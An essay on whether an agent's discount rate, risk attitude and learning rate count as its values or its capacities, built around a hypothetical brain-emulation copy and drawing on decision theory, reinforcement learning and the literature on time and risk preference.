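# Whether discount rates, risk attitudes and learning rates count as values or capacities

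## Three parameters of choice and a copied brain

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists describe a decision-maker in much the same way. They write down what the agent wants and add a few numbers for how steeply it discounts delayed rewards, how it treats risk, and how fast it learns from surprise. They then use the wants and the numbers together to predict what the agent will choose. The wants are plainly the agent's values, but people who work with the numbers every day classify them differently from one another.

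Suppose someone copies a person's brain into a computer. The copy has the original's memories and professes the same ideals. It loves the same people, admires the same kind of life and plans to save for old age. But when each is offered $60 today or $100 in thirty days, the original waits for the $100 and the copy takes the $60. Does the copy have different values, or does it have the same values and pursue them less well?

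Here, a value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and it determines what counts as success for that agent. A capacity is an ability that determines how well the agent achieves what it cares about. An adult who loses at chess to a child may have missed the child's threats, or may have seen them all and wanted the child to win. Only the adult who missed the threats failed at what she was trying to do, but the moves can be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the moves alone whether she failed. "Parameter" refers to any of the three numbers discussed here, the discount rate, the risk attitude and the learning rate.

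### The discount rate

A discount rate is how fast the weight of a reward falls as its delay grows. In the hyperbolic formula a reward that arrives after a delay D has the weight

1 / (1 + kD),

where k is the discount rate. Let the original have k = 0.01 per day. A delay of thirty days then gives a weight of 1/1.3, so that $100 in thirty days is worth about $76.90 now, and the original refuses $60 today. Let the copy have k = 0.05. Its weight for the same delay is 1/2.5, the $100 is worth $40 to it, and it takes the $60.

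The exponential formula weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is usually between 0 and 1. Unlike k, γ increases with patience. A daily γ of about 0.991 would reproduce the original's valuation of the $100, and a daily γ of about 0.970 would reproduce the copy's.

Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting reduces the reward's weight by the same fraction. Under hyperbolic discounting, the early days reduce it by a larger fraction than the later ones. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) shows that with k = 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, while the tenth leaves ten elevenths of it. A hyperbolic discounter can therefore change its mind merely because time passes. If we push both of the copy's payments back by the same number of days, it still prefers the $60 for delays of up to 25 days. Beyond that it prefers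 the $100, so it agrees with the original about payments next year even though they disagree about today's. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.970 would choose the smaller sum whatever the date. A steady preference for early money looks rather like a value, while one that reverses as the day approaches looks more like a lapse, though a person may also care about the present day for its own sake.

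Choices between sums of money are an imperfect guide to pure time preference, caring less about a good only because it comes later. Someone may take the $60 because the payer looks unreliable or because the rent is due. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time discounting and time preference*, reviewed three decades of research on such choices, found a "spectacular variation" in the implied discount rates across studies, and insisted on separating time preference from everything else that affects the choice. So we must stipulate that the payment is certain, the copy needs money no more urgently than the original, and only k differs.

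### Risk attitude

A risk attitude is an agent's readiness to accept a chance of something worse for a chance of something better. The standard theory here is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. To evaluate a gamble, multiply the utility of each outcome z by its probability p(z) and add up the results:

EU = Σ p(z) U(z).

The agent chooses the gamble with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have this form exactly when they meet certain conditions. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) uses a version with four conditions. First, an agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. Second, if it prefers neither A to B nor B to C, it does not prefer A to C. Third, mixing A and B with the same chance of the same third gamble does not change its preference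 between them. Fourth, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C. The preferences then determine the utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

The original next chooses between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. For sums of this size, its utility rises in proportion to money, so the flip's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it finds exactly as good as the gamble, is $50. It therefore turns down the $40, while a second copy, otherwise faithful to the original, takes it.

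Expected utility theory can describe this second copy only by giving it a curved utility function. If its utility is, say, the square root of the money, the coin flip has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25, while a sure $40 has a utility of 6.3. On this description, the copy's risk attitude is part of how much it values each further dollar rather than a separate number, so a change in its risk attitude is a change in what it wants. Other theories keep the utilities the same and add a separate component, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk function, which reweights probabilities. The second copy could then want money exactly as the original does and still take the $40. Whether caution is part of what the copy wants therefore depends partly on which theory we use to describe it.

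Moghimi and colleagues give a small example in which risk attitude and discounting vary but the rewards do not. An agent on a grid can reach six cells, the nearest after two moves and the farthest after twelve. Each cell gives one of two equally likely rewards, except the fourth, which always gives 20. The agent may be neutral about risk, mildly averse to it or strongly averse, and it may discount exponentially or hyperbolically. Each of the six combinations has a different best destination.

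| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Cell 2 (70 or 0) | Cell 1 (40 or 0) |
| Mildly averse | Cell 3 (40 or 10) | Cell 5 (70 or 20) |
| Strongly averse | Cell 4 (20 for certain) | Cell 6 (40 or 30) |

Moghimi and colleagues computed each agent's plan exactly, and each plan is the best possible by that agent's own criterion. That favours counting the parameters as part of what defines success. But someone who thinks the real aim is the highest average payoff, whenever it comes, can accept the same arithmetic and conclude that five of the six agents fall short, because they don't go to cell 5, which has the highest average (45).

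### The learning rate

The third parameter concerns what an agent expects. A learning rate, written α (alpha), is the fraction of each prediction error by which the agent corrects its estimate, and a prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If V is the estimate and r the reward, then after each trial

V becomes V + α(r − V).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the rule to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who in 1972 were trying to explain an odd result with rats. The rats had learned that a noise predicted a shock. They were then given the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock, and afterwards they showed no fear of the light alone. The noise already predicted the shock, so the shock didn't surprise them, and without surprise they learned nothing about the light.

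Suppose the original has a learning rate of α = 0.1 and expects nothing from a new venture that pays $10 every time. Over the first three payments, its estimate rises to $1, then $1.90, then $2.71. The estimate of a third copy, with α = 0.5, rises to $5, then $7.50, then $8.75. The two enjoy the $10 equally, but they expect different amounts from the venture, so for a while they will choose differently. Of the three parameters, the learning rate looks least like a value. Few people would say they care about correcting their errors by a tenth rather than a half, although people do prize an open mind, and some prize loyalty to a first impression.

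### A preference for economists, a setting for engineers

Rawat reports that economists treat the discount factor as a primitive of preference, a part of what the agent is like that the analyst must recover from the agent's choices. Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from the assumptions that the agent prefers earlier rewards to later ones that are otherwise equal and that its preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates.

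The same symbol, γ, has a mathematical use in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity if γ is 1, but to 1/(1 − γ) if γ is smaller. A γ below 1 also guarantees that the standard calculation settles on a single answer. Engineers therefore often choose γ as a tuning parameter, without making any claim about what anybody prefers. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up such learning with earlier data, gives a rule of thumb based only on the length of the task. It sets γ to (T/5 − 1)/(T/5), where T is the number of steps, and keeps the result between 0.95 and 0.995. A task of 200 steps gets a γ of 0.975.

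When data are scarce, a program with a lower γ, which looks less far ahead, can even perform better than one that tries to take everything into account. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several learning methods, reducing γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term of the kind engineers use to keep a program from fitting too closely to a few examples. In such a case, engineers use one discount factor to judge success and install another in the program, and the program may score best on the first when the two differ. In the puzzle about the copy, if a person's k is like the factor used to judge success, the copy has a new idea of success, but if it is like the installed factor, the copy has only become better or worse at achieving the old one.

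In practice the two overlap. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount factor, γ, ideally comes from the task, yet researchers lower it to get stable performance even where the objective includes no discounting. Some engineers also see γ as more than a tuning setting. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) has "hyperparameter", the engineers' word for a setting, in its title, but defines γ by the agent's preference for immediate over future rewards. Its example is a program that plans treatment for type 2 diabetes. A patient who wants tight control of blood sugar before an important event could ask for a lower γ until the event is over.

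Pitis objects to the engineers' habit because nobody had established that a fixed γ suits general use, for instance as a model of what people prefer. He starts from seven axioms of rational planning and derives a discount factor that can vary with the situation and the action. It can even exceed 1 for a time, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. He also points out that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant, endless reward by more than 10 per cent. Anyone copying a person's patience would therefore have to get γ right to the third decimal place.

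### Brain emulation and its likely errors

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the term for models that produce the behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. It contrasts these with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions but will most likely invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

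No human emulation exists. The largest piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues listed as mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Stanford University has announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, but the planned twin is an AI model trained on some 14,000 hours of scans from about 100 people, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility and scientific use. The research roadmap in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a working twin of the human brain twenty years away. Scientists have not yet emulated even the fruit fly, whose wiring they have mapped completely. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026)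 that "we have not uploaded flies", after videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread in September 2026.

Mineault explains that a wiring map shows how many connections run from one neuron to another. It omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers must guess or fit them. In one fly simulation he describes, the modellers gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all the connections by one constant, which they found by trial and error. Most maps also lack molecular detail, and most models leave out neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which small groups of cells release over wide areas of the brain.

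These are the chemicals that neuroscientists associate with the three parameters. Avery and Krichmar (2017), in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, review Kenji Doya's proposal that dopamine carries the prediction error, serotonin controls γ and acetylcholine controls α. The assignments are open to dispute, and other modellers have assigned α to serotonin or noradrenaline. But the link between serotonin and patience has some experimental support. When researchers temporarily lowered volunteers' serotonin with a special diet, the volunteers leaned towards small immediate rewards over larger, later ones. Presumably their memories and principles stayed the same. An emulation with every connection in place but slightly wrong chemistry could go wrong in the same way, and it would be hard to detect the fault by asking the copy what it remembers or believes in.

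### Four positions

Philosophers and scientists have proposed four answers, or done work that supports them. The first is that impatience and caution are among the things a person values, so the copy that takes the $60 wants something different from what the original wants. The second is that they are limits on foresight and calculation, so the copy has the original's aims but foresees less or calculates less well. Buchak's work on risk suggests a third answer, that a parameter can be a person's way of pursuing ends rather than another end or a skill at achieving them. The fourth, sceptical answer is that no fact separates wants from abilities, since the same behaviour fits many ways of dividing the two, and that the question about the copy has no answer until someone says what the answer will be used for.

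## The view that impatience and caution are things a person values

Two sisters have waited years for the same film. Only bad seats are left for opening night, but good ones are available a week later. The film will be just as good then, and both sisters are sure they could go on either evening. One takes a bad seat on opening night, and the other takes a good seat the week after. They know the same things and neither has miscalculated, so the only difference between them seems to be that one cares more about seeing the film soon. Podgorski gives a similar example about himself in *Rationality and Time Bias*, where he buys tickets for the first night even though he would get a better seat by waiting.

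The same reasoning applies to risk. In *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2017), Stefánsson and Bradley imagine two people, Ann and Bob, who agree about the odds and value every sum of money alike. Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, but Bob will pay at most $3. Telling Bob the odds wouldn't improve his choice, because he already knows them and likes the gamble less than Ann does.

If people with the same information, making no errors, can differ only in what they want, then the copy that takes $60 today and the copy that takes the sure $40 both want something the original doesn't, even though all three state the same ideals. Similarly, two parents may both truthfully say that they love their children and their work, but one will give up an evening at home for a small advance at the office and the other won't. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares discounting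 to an exchange rate between future and present currency. People seldom mention such rates when they list their ideals, so a copy could sincerely repeat the original's list and still have different priorities.

Critics raise two objections to this argument by elimination. Buchak thinks people can also differ in how they pursue their ends, which she considers neither a belief nor a desire. Many philosophers and economists have held that the sister who rushes to the opening night does make an error.

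### Caution in the standard theory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility using gambles. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and we assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. B's utility is then the chance of getting A at which the person finds a gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. If that chance is 3/4, B has a utility of 3/4. The gamble's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so it equals B's utility by construction.

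This is why the theory can describe a cautious person only by giving them a curved utility function for money, such as the square root used earlier for the second copy. Caution is already a fact about desire in this description, but only about the desire for money.

The philosopher John Watkins objected that someone may value each further dollar as much as the last and still refuse favourable bets because she dislikes gambling. Suppose she thinks B only slightly better than C, but would give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were at least 99 per cent. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives B a utility of 0.99. This figure is high because she dislikes gambling, but the method treats it as a measure of how much she values B.

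Bengt Hansson, another philosopher, described the opposite case. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he likes and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst trained in the standard theory tells him he must be averse to risk. The gambler answers that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, but a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him, so he would be risking a real loss for no real gain. Someone else might refuse the same offer because they dislike risk, and the standard theory would describe both people with the same utility curve.

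Economists often reply that utility is only a mathematical summary of choices, so it doesn't matter if one curve covers two states of mind. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that we also use utility to explain choices and to advise people, and both uses require desires that exist before the choices do. The economists' reply also doesn't help with the copy, because everyone already agrees about what the copy chooses and the question is what it wants.

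### A desire about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley keep the idea that caution is a desire but change what the desire is about. They start from a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who measured how desirable it would be for a statement to be true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [V(A)P(A) + V(B)P(B)] / P(A or B),

where V is desirability and P is the agent's degree of belief. The good news that one of two things is true is worth the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. Nothing in the formula mentions lotteries, so it can measure desires without assuming anything about how people treat risk.

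They then add statements about objective chances to the things a person can desire. "I have a half chance of winning $100" describes a way the world might be, just as "I have $50" does, and a person can want it more or less. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory becomes a special case, in which the desirability of any lottery follows the expected utility formula, with desirabilities in place of utilities. People whose desires fit this formula care about chances only as a means to prizes, so once they know whether they have won, they don't care what the chance was.

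Stefánsson and Bradley don't require the formula to hold. Suppose $100 has a desirability of 1, nothing has a desirability of 0, and sums in between are in proportion. The original gives a half chance of $100 a desirability of 0.5, the same as $50. The cautious copy prefers a sure $40 to the half chance, so it gives the half chance a desirability below 0.4. Both would be equally glad to have any given sum, but the copy desires the half chance less.

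*How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2015) gives two examples of people who care about a chance for its own sake. A mountaineer has no wish to die, but she finds a climb hardly worth doing without some risk of death or injury. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that she wants more than excitement, because she would not accept an equally exciting simulated climb as a substitute. In the other example, a man doesn't want his father's spare watch, but he is outraged when his father decides to give it to his sibling, and satisfied when his father agrees to toss a coin for it. The examples show that people can value chances in this way, though neither the love of danger nor the wish for fair treatment is much like everyday caution about money.

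The more general reason for calling everyday caution a desire is that we adjust our beliefs to fit the world, but try to adjust the world to fit our desires. As long as Bob is cautious, he will arrange his affairs so that he does tolerably well whatever happens, turning down certain bets and hedging the risks he can't avoid.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way that contradicts the standard theory. In the version that Stefánsson and Bradley use, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

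| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also prefer L3 to L4. By the standard theory, preferring L2 to L1 means that

0.01 [u($1m) − u($0)] > 0.1 [u($5m) − u($1m)].

Lotteries L3 and L4 differ on the same tickets and by the same amounts, so preferring L3 to L4 means the left side is smaller than the right. No utilities for money can satisfy both conditions.

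If chances matter in themselves, the conflict disappears. Moving from L1 to L2 reduces the chance of getting nothing from 1 per cent to zero, while moving from L3 to L4 reduces it from 90 per cent to 89. People can consistently care more about eliminating a risk than about slightly reducing a large one.

A result by the economist Matthew Rabin is further evidence that a curved utility for money can't fully explain caution about risk. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever her wealth is below $300,000. If the curve alone explains her refusals, then with $290,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Hardly anybody would refuse that second bet, including the many sensible people who would refuse the first.

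It is harder to tell how much of a person's caution is about chances and how much is about money. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the typical subject valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, a 25 per cent chance at $25, a 50 per cent chance at $36, a 75 per cent chance at $52 and a 95 per cent chance at $78. The first five percentage points were worth $14 and the last five $22, while the 25 points from 25 to 50 per cent were worth only $11. These prices are the rates at which people trade money for chances, and Stefánsson and Bradley grant that we can't work out from them how strongly people desire either one.

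Most people will pay more to bet on a fair coin than on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when they don't know which. A bet on the second coin either is certain to win or has no chance, so by Jeffrey's formula it is worth half as much as the prize. Anyone who prefers the fair coin must therefore value a half chance at more than half the prize. But the cautious copy values a half chance at less than that, so it should prefer the second coin, which few people do. To describe someone who is cautious and also likes to know the odds, Stefánsson and Bradley let the desirability of money curve as well as that of chances. Much of ordinary caution may therefore lie in the desire for money, where von Neumann and Morgenstern put it. The verdict on the copy would be the same, since a change in how it desires money is still a change in its desires.

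Critics also charge that people who make the Allais choices can't stick to a plan. Suppose we first tell the chooser only whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, both problems become a choice between a sure $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. But the chooser planned to take the sure million in the first problem and the gamble in the second, so the plan has to change in one of them.

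In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson reply that arguments of this kind assume that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and that a plan is exactly as good as the single gamble it amounts to. People who value chances can reject both assumptions. An official with one gift and two equally deserving people may want to toss a coin for it. After the toss, the official hands over the gift and doesn't toss again, because the loser has already had a fair chance and that still matters. This reply is convincing for fairness but less so for the Allais chooser, who would have to keep caring about a risk of getting nothing after escaping it.

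### Equal concern for every part of one's life

Pure time preference is the corresponding desire to have good things sooner. The main objection to it is that it is irrational. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that his feelings next year should be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute", provided he could be equally sure of them. A century later, John Rawls agreed that a good's timing alone gives us no rational ground for caring about it more or less. Both accepted that we may give less weight to a later good because it is less certain, but not merely because it is later.

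Podgorski illustrates what the objection assumes with an imaginary man called Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Pain hurts him no more on a Monday than on any other day, but he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. Almost everyone thinks something is wrong with Garfield. The natural explanation is that a reasonable person ignores differences that give no reason to prefer one option to another, and that the day of the week is such a difference. If so, whether a pleasure comes this week or next seems to be such a difference too.

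But Podgorski shows that this explanation conflicts with several widely held views. David Hume thought a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses useless means to satisfy it. Followers of Hume usually add that desires must not contradict one another, and Garfield's don't. Other philosophers accept that there can be reasons for desires but don't think a desire is irrational just because there is no reason for or against it. Still others think that wanting something gives us a reason to pursue it, in which case Garfield has a reason to avoid Mondays.

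The objection still fails if it appeals to self-interest. The impatient sister does get less total enjoyment than she could have had, but that makes her irrational only if people must put their own overall good first to be rational. We don't usually think they must. For example, we don't call a painter irrational for giving up comfort and health to make something beautiful.

Podgorski thinks these arguments are about as strong against impatience as against Garfield. Anyone who defends the impatient sister by appealing to Hume must therefore defend Garfield too. Some philosophers would rather find a better reason for caring less about the distant future, such as weakening ties to one's later self, but a person who cares less for that reason is not discounting the future simply because it is later.

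Even if Sidgwick and Rawls are right that impatience is unreasonable, an unreasonable desire is still a desire. Garfield's horror of Monday pain is among the things he cares about most, and better foresight or quicker arithmetic would only help him avoid that pain more reliably. A critic who thinks impatience is a defect of ability would also have to show that failing to care equally about all times is like failing to see or calculate, and neither Sidgwick's remark nor Rawls's establishes that.

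### Exponential discounting as a rule of reason

Economists have mostly followed Hume: they do not criticise any preference on its own, and object only to preferences that conflict with each other. They therefore allow any discount rate but often insist on the exponential formula. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the formula in 1937, said it was not a guide to how people ought to behave. Economists began to treat it as one after 1955, when Robert Strotz published a proof that they took to mean that only exponential discounters stick to their plans.

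The impatient copy, with its hyperbolic k of 0.05 per day, shows why this seemed important. If someone promises it $60 in thirty days, then offers to exchange this for $100 in sixty days for a small fee, it pays, because it now values the $60 at $24 and the $100 at $25. Thirty days later it faces its original choice between $60 at once and $100 in thirty days, and again prefers the $60, so it pays a second fee to change back. Unlike an exponential discounter, it has paid two fees to end up with the $60 it was promised at the start.

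Callender finds a gap in the argument. Most experiments ask people about several dates in a single sitting. A typical subject prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. She holds both preferences at once, and they are about different things, so she has not changed her mind. She will lose money only if she switches when the year is up. Economists assumed that she would, because they assumed that people discount in the same way whatever the date. In a field experiment by Janssens, Kramer and Swart in rural Nigeria, more people violated that assumption than reversed an earlier choice. Only about half of those who reversed a choice had shown the supposedly irrational pattern. Some of the others had suffered an unexpected loss of income, which is a good reason to want money sooner.

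Even a real reversal need not be irrational. To exploit the copy, a trader must know when it will switch and at what price, and few of us ever meet such a trader. People also change over the years, and we don't admire the consistency of a man who buys a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago. Callender adds that someone who follows the exponential formula can still be foolish, since a person who spends a fortune in one weekend may be discounting exponentially at a very steep rate.

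*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the best version of the economists' case. If our preferences should not depend on where "now" falls or on the calendar date, then we must discount exponentially, but the rate can be anything. Requiring a rate of zero would take the stronger principle that the length of a delay never matters, and the paper suggests that nobody can defend this principle while agreeing with Hume about preferences. So even those who accept the exponential formula as a rule of reason can regard the rate as a matter of taste.

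Callender also complicates the view that impatience is a value, however, because he doubts that we can separate a pure preference about time from our knowledge that we will age, change and die. Nobody supposes that people have a pure taste for nearness in space. In an example from *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, someone who won't go to a baseball game across town because it is too far is thinking of the traffic. If impatience is like that, k summarises many separate reasons for wanting things soon. Changing the copy's k would then change some of those reasons, and we would need to know which ones before we could say whether its values had changed.

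### Dispositions that are not desires

Calling impatience and caution desires would be trivial if every lasting tendency to choose in a certain way were a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley can answer this objection with their remark that we try to make the world fit our desires, which is not true of every such tendency. A forgetful man may leave umbrellas on trains year after year, but he doesn't plan his journeys in order to lose them, and he may well write his address on the handle so that they are returned. Bob, by contrast, acts on his caution by buying insurance to reduce the risks he faces.

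The test needs to be stricter, because someone who has misread the odds will also turn down the bet and may buy insurance. We can also ask what happens when the person learns more. Someone who misread the odds stops being reluctant once we explain them, whereas Bob gets better at avoiding risk if we teach him more about finance. By this standard, forgetfulness, miscounting and misjudging how long a month will feel are not desires. A learning rate doesn't seem to be one either, though some people may care about how readily they change their minds. Stefánsson and Bradley may not welcome this addition, since they want their account of risk attitudes to cover irrational people as well as rational ones.

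The cautious copy passes the tightened test, and so would an impatient copy that discounted exponentially. The hyperbolic copy is harder to place. When the payments are a month or more away, it wants the $100 and might sensibly pay to lock in that choice. When the $60 is due, it wants the $60 and would pay to undo the lock. Explaining this to the copy needn't remove either wish. A defender can say that the copy has two conflicting desires, like a smoker who wants to give up and also wants a cigarette. But a value is supposed to determine what counts as success for the agent, and if both wishes are values, the copy fails by one of them whichever payment it takes.

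## The view that they are limits on foresight and calculation

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that the same thing looks larger from nearby than from a distance, and suggests that people who take a small pleasure today and lose a large one later make the same kind of mistake. They lack a skill he calls the art of measurement. If he is right, the copy that takes $60 today wants what the original wants but misjudges which payment is worth more.

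Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, finds similar diagnoses in David Hume and the economist Arthur Pigou. Hume's followers tolerate impatience, but Hume thought that near things draw us towards trivial goods because they strike the imagination more forcefully than remote ones. Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". His evidence was that past pleasures shrink in the mind just as future ones do. Since nobody can be impatient for a pleasure that is over, the shrinking must come from the imagination. This is a fair argument that we imagine pleasures less vividly when they are distant in time, but it does not establish whether that is why people take the $60.

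The comparison with eyesight is also incomplete. A distant tower looks small, but adults don't believe it is small, because they have learned to allow for the distance. If impatience is the same kind of illusion, we need to know why sensible people don't correct for it.

### Patient agents with blurred foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, assume that an agent sees future rewards imprecisely rather than valuing them less. Such an agent should give less weight to what it foresees, and this correction for imprecision makes it appear impatient.

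Their agent cares equally about all times. It doesn't know how much it will enjoy a reward that arrives after a delay D, so it imagines the reward and forms an impression s of the true enjoyment u:

s = u + noise.

The noise averages zero, so the agent's impressions are not too high or too low on average. The variance of the noise, which is the average squared error, grows with the delay. Let it be ND for a delay of D days, where N is the variance for one day. The agent also knows from experience how good rewards of this kind tend to be. This gives it a prior, the estimate it would make without imagining anything, with mean m and variance P.

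To make the best estimate, the agent weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The impression's share of the total weight is then

(1/ND) / (1/ND + 1/P) = 1 / (1 + (N/P)D).

The agent starts from m and moves this fraction of the way towards s. If m is zero, the estimate is simply the impression multiplied by the fraction. Because impressions are correct on average, the average estimate is

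u / (1 + kD), where k = N/P.

This is the hyperbolic formula. An agent with no time preference behaves, on average, as though it discounted the future. Here k measures how noisy the agent's foresight is relative to how much the rewards it has met have varied.

On this view, the original's k of 0.01 per day means that each day of delay adds noise with a hundredth of the prior variance, and $76.90 is its average estimate of the later payment's value. If the copy's noise has five times the variance, its k is 0.05 and its average estimate is $40, so it usually takes the $60, although it wants the same things as the original. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that more intelligent people have less noise because they run more mental simulations and average them. Averaging n simulations divides the variance by n, so the two could differ only in that the original imagines the later payment five times before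 choosing and the copy imagines it once.

The word "usually" matters here because noisy foresight also makes choices vary. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of $100 and each agent imagines the later payment afresh every time we make the offer. Gabaix and Laibson's formula then implies that the original would take the $60 about a third of the time and the copy about two thirds of the time. A copy that took it every time would look more like an agent with a settled preference.

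Gabaix and Laibson compare such an agent to a driver who sees a pothole far ahead. Swerving would mean a loss of 2 units of utility, and hitting the hole would mean a loss of 4. Most potholes are minor, so the driver's prior has a mean loss of 1 and a variance of 1, while the view from that distance has a noise variance of 9. The driver's estimate therefore moves, on average, only a tenth of the way from 1 to 4, to 1.3. The driver stays on course because this is less than the loss from swerving, not because a bump matters less when it is in the future.

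The driver's calculation has the same form as the rule for learning from surprise. The learning rate α should be smaller when the evidence is noisier, so it too can look like a means of estimating well rather than something the agent cares about.

### Changes of mind without a wish for restraint

Gabaix and Laibson's agent switches from the $100 to the $60 as the payments draw near, as the hyperbolic copy does. When both payments are months away, its estimates of their value are almost equally imprecise, and it prefers the larger one. Once the $60 is available, it knows the value of the $60 exactly but still estimates that of the $100 imprecisely. Unlike the hyperbolic copy, it has no wish to lock in its earlier choice, because it expects its later self to be better informed.

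People seem to have little desire for restraints on their future choices. Gabaix and Laibson point out that few businesses sell such restraints, and that most participants in experiments will pay little or nothing for them. But a true hyperbolic discounter who fails to foresee the change of mind won't pay either, so we can't infer from the lack of demand which kind of agent we are dealing with.

If impatience comes from poor foresight, it should diminish with experience and time to think, and increase when the mind is busy. Monkeys that chose between earlier and later rewards in an abstract computer task seemed to discount by 10 per cent per second, which would make planning even a minute ahead pointless. The same monkeys discounted very little in a task that had the same timing but resembled foraging. People also choose more patiently when experimenters make them wait an hour before deciding,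 and less patiently when they are drunk or doing another mental task. Discount rates measured in one area of life correlate only weakly with those measured in another, which is easier to explain if each person foresees some things better than others than if each person has a single preference for earlier rewards.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) measured how unsure people were about which choice was best for them. Less certain participants treated different delays as more alike, which made them look very impatient over short delays and less so over long ones. Those who were nervous about making a mistake were also twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who simply wanted the money sooner would have had less reason to follow that advice, though anxious people may also defer to experts about their tastes.

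Not all the evidence on mental load fits Gabaix and Laibson's version. Jane Ebert and Drazen Prelec found that people under load became less sensitive to the length of a delay and gave more weight to the most distant rewards. If load only added noise and the prior average were zero, those rewards should have lost weight. The result fits Enke and Graeber's idea better, since people who can't think carefully about a delay may treat it as one of ordinary length.

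### Caution from a rough sense of number

People can tell a cloud of 10 dots from one of 20 about as reliably as they can tell 100 from 200. Psychologists explain this by supposing that the brain represents a quantity by its logarithm, with a random error of constant size. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, cite evidence that we use the same rough sense of size for written numbers when we judge quickly, even if we can repeat the exact figures. They show that this imprecision can make someone who only wants the most money on average look cautious.

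Let the error have a variance of ν², and let σ² be the variance of the logarithms of the sums that the person expects to meet. The best estimate again moves only part of the way from the prior towards the impression, by the fraction

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

On a logarithmic scale this compresses ratios. If a prize X is really X/C times as large as a sure sum C, it typically seems only (X/C)^β times as large. Khaw and colleagues assume that the person knows the chance p of winning exactly, so nothing compresses that. The person then takes the gamble half the time when p(X/C)^β = 1, which gives a certainty equivalent of

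C = X p^(1/β).

With no error, β is 1 and a coin flip for $100 is worth $50, as it is to the original. If the error variance is half the prior variance, β is 2/3 and the coin flip is worth about $35. So the cautious copy that takes a sure $40 may want the highest average payoff, just as the original does, but have a poorer sense of how much more $100 is than $40.

The required premium is the same percentage at every stake, as long as the sums are small. This answers Rabin's puzzle about people who refuse small favourable bets. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one participant accepted about half the time when offered an even chance of winning 10.7 cents for five cents, a prize 7 per cent larger than a fair bet would offer. A small error in the sense of number explains that premium without implying that the participant is absurdly timid about large bets.

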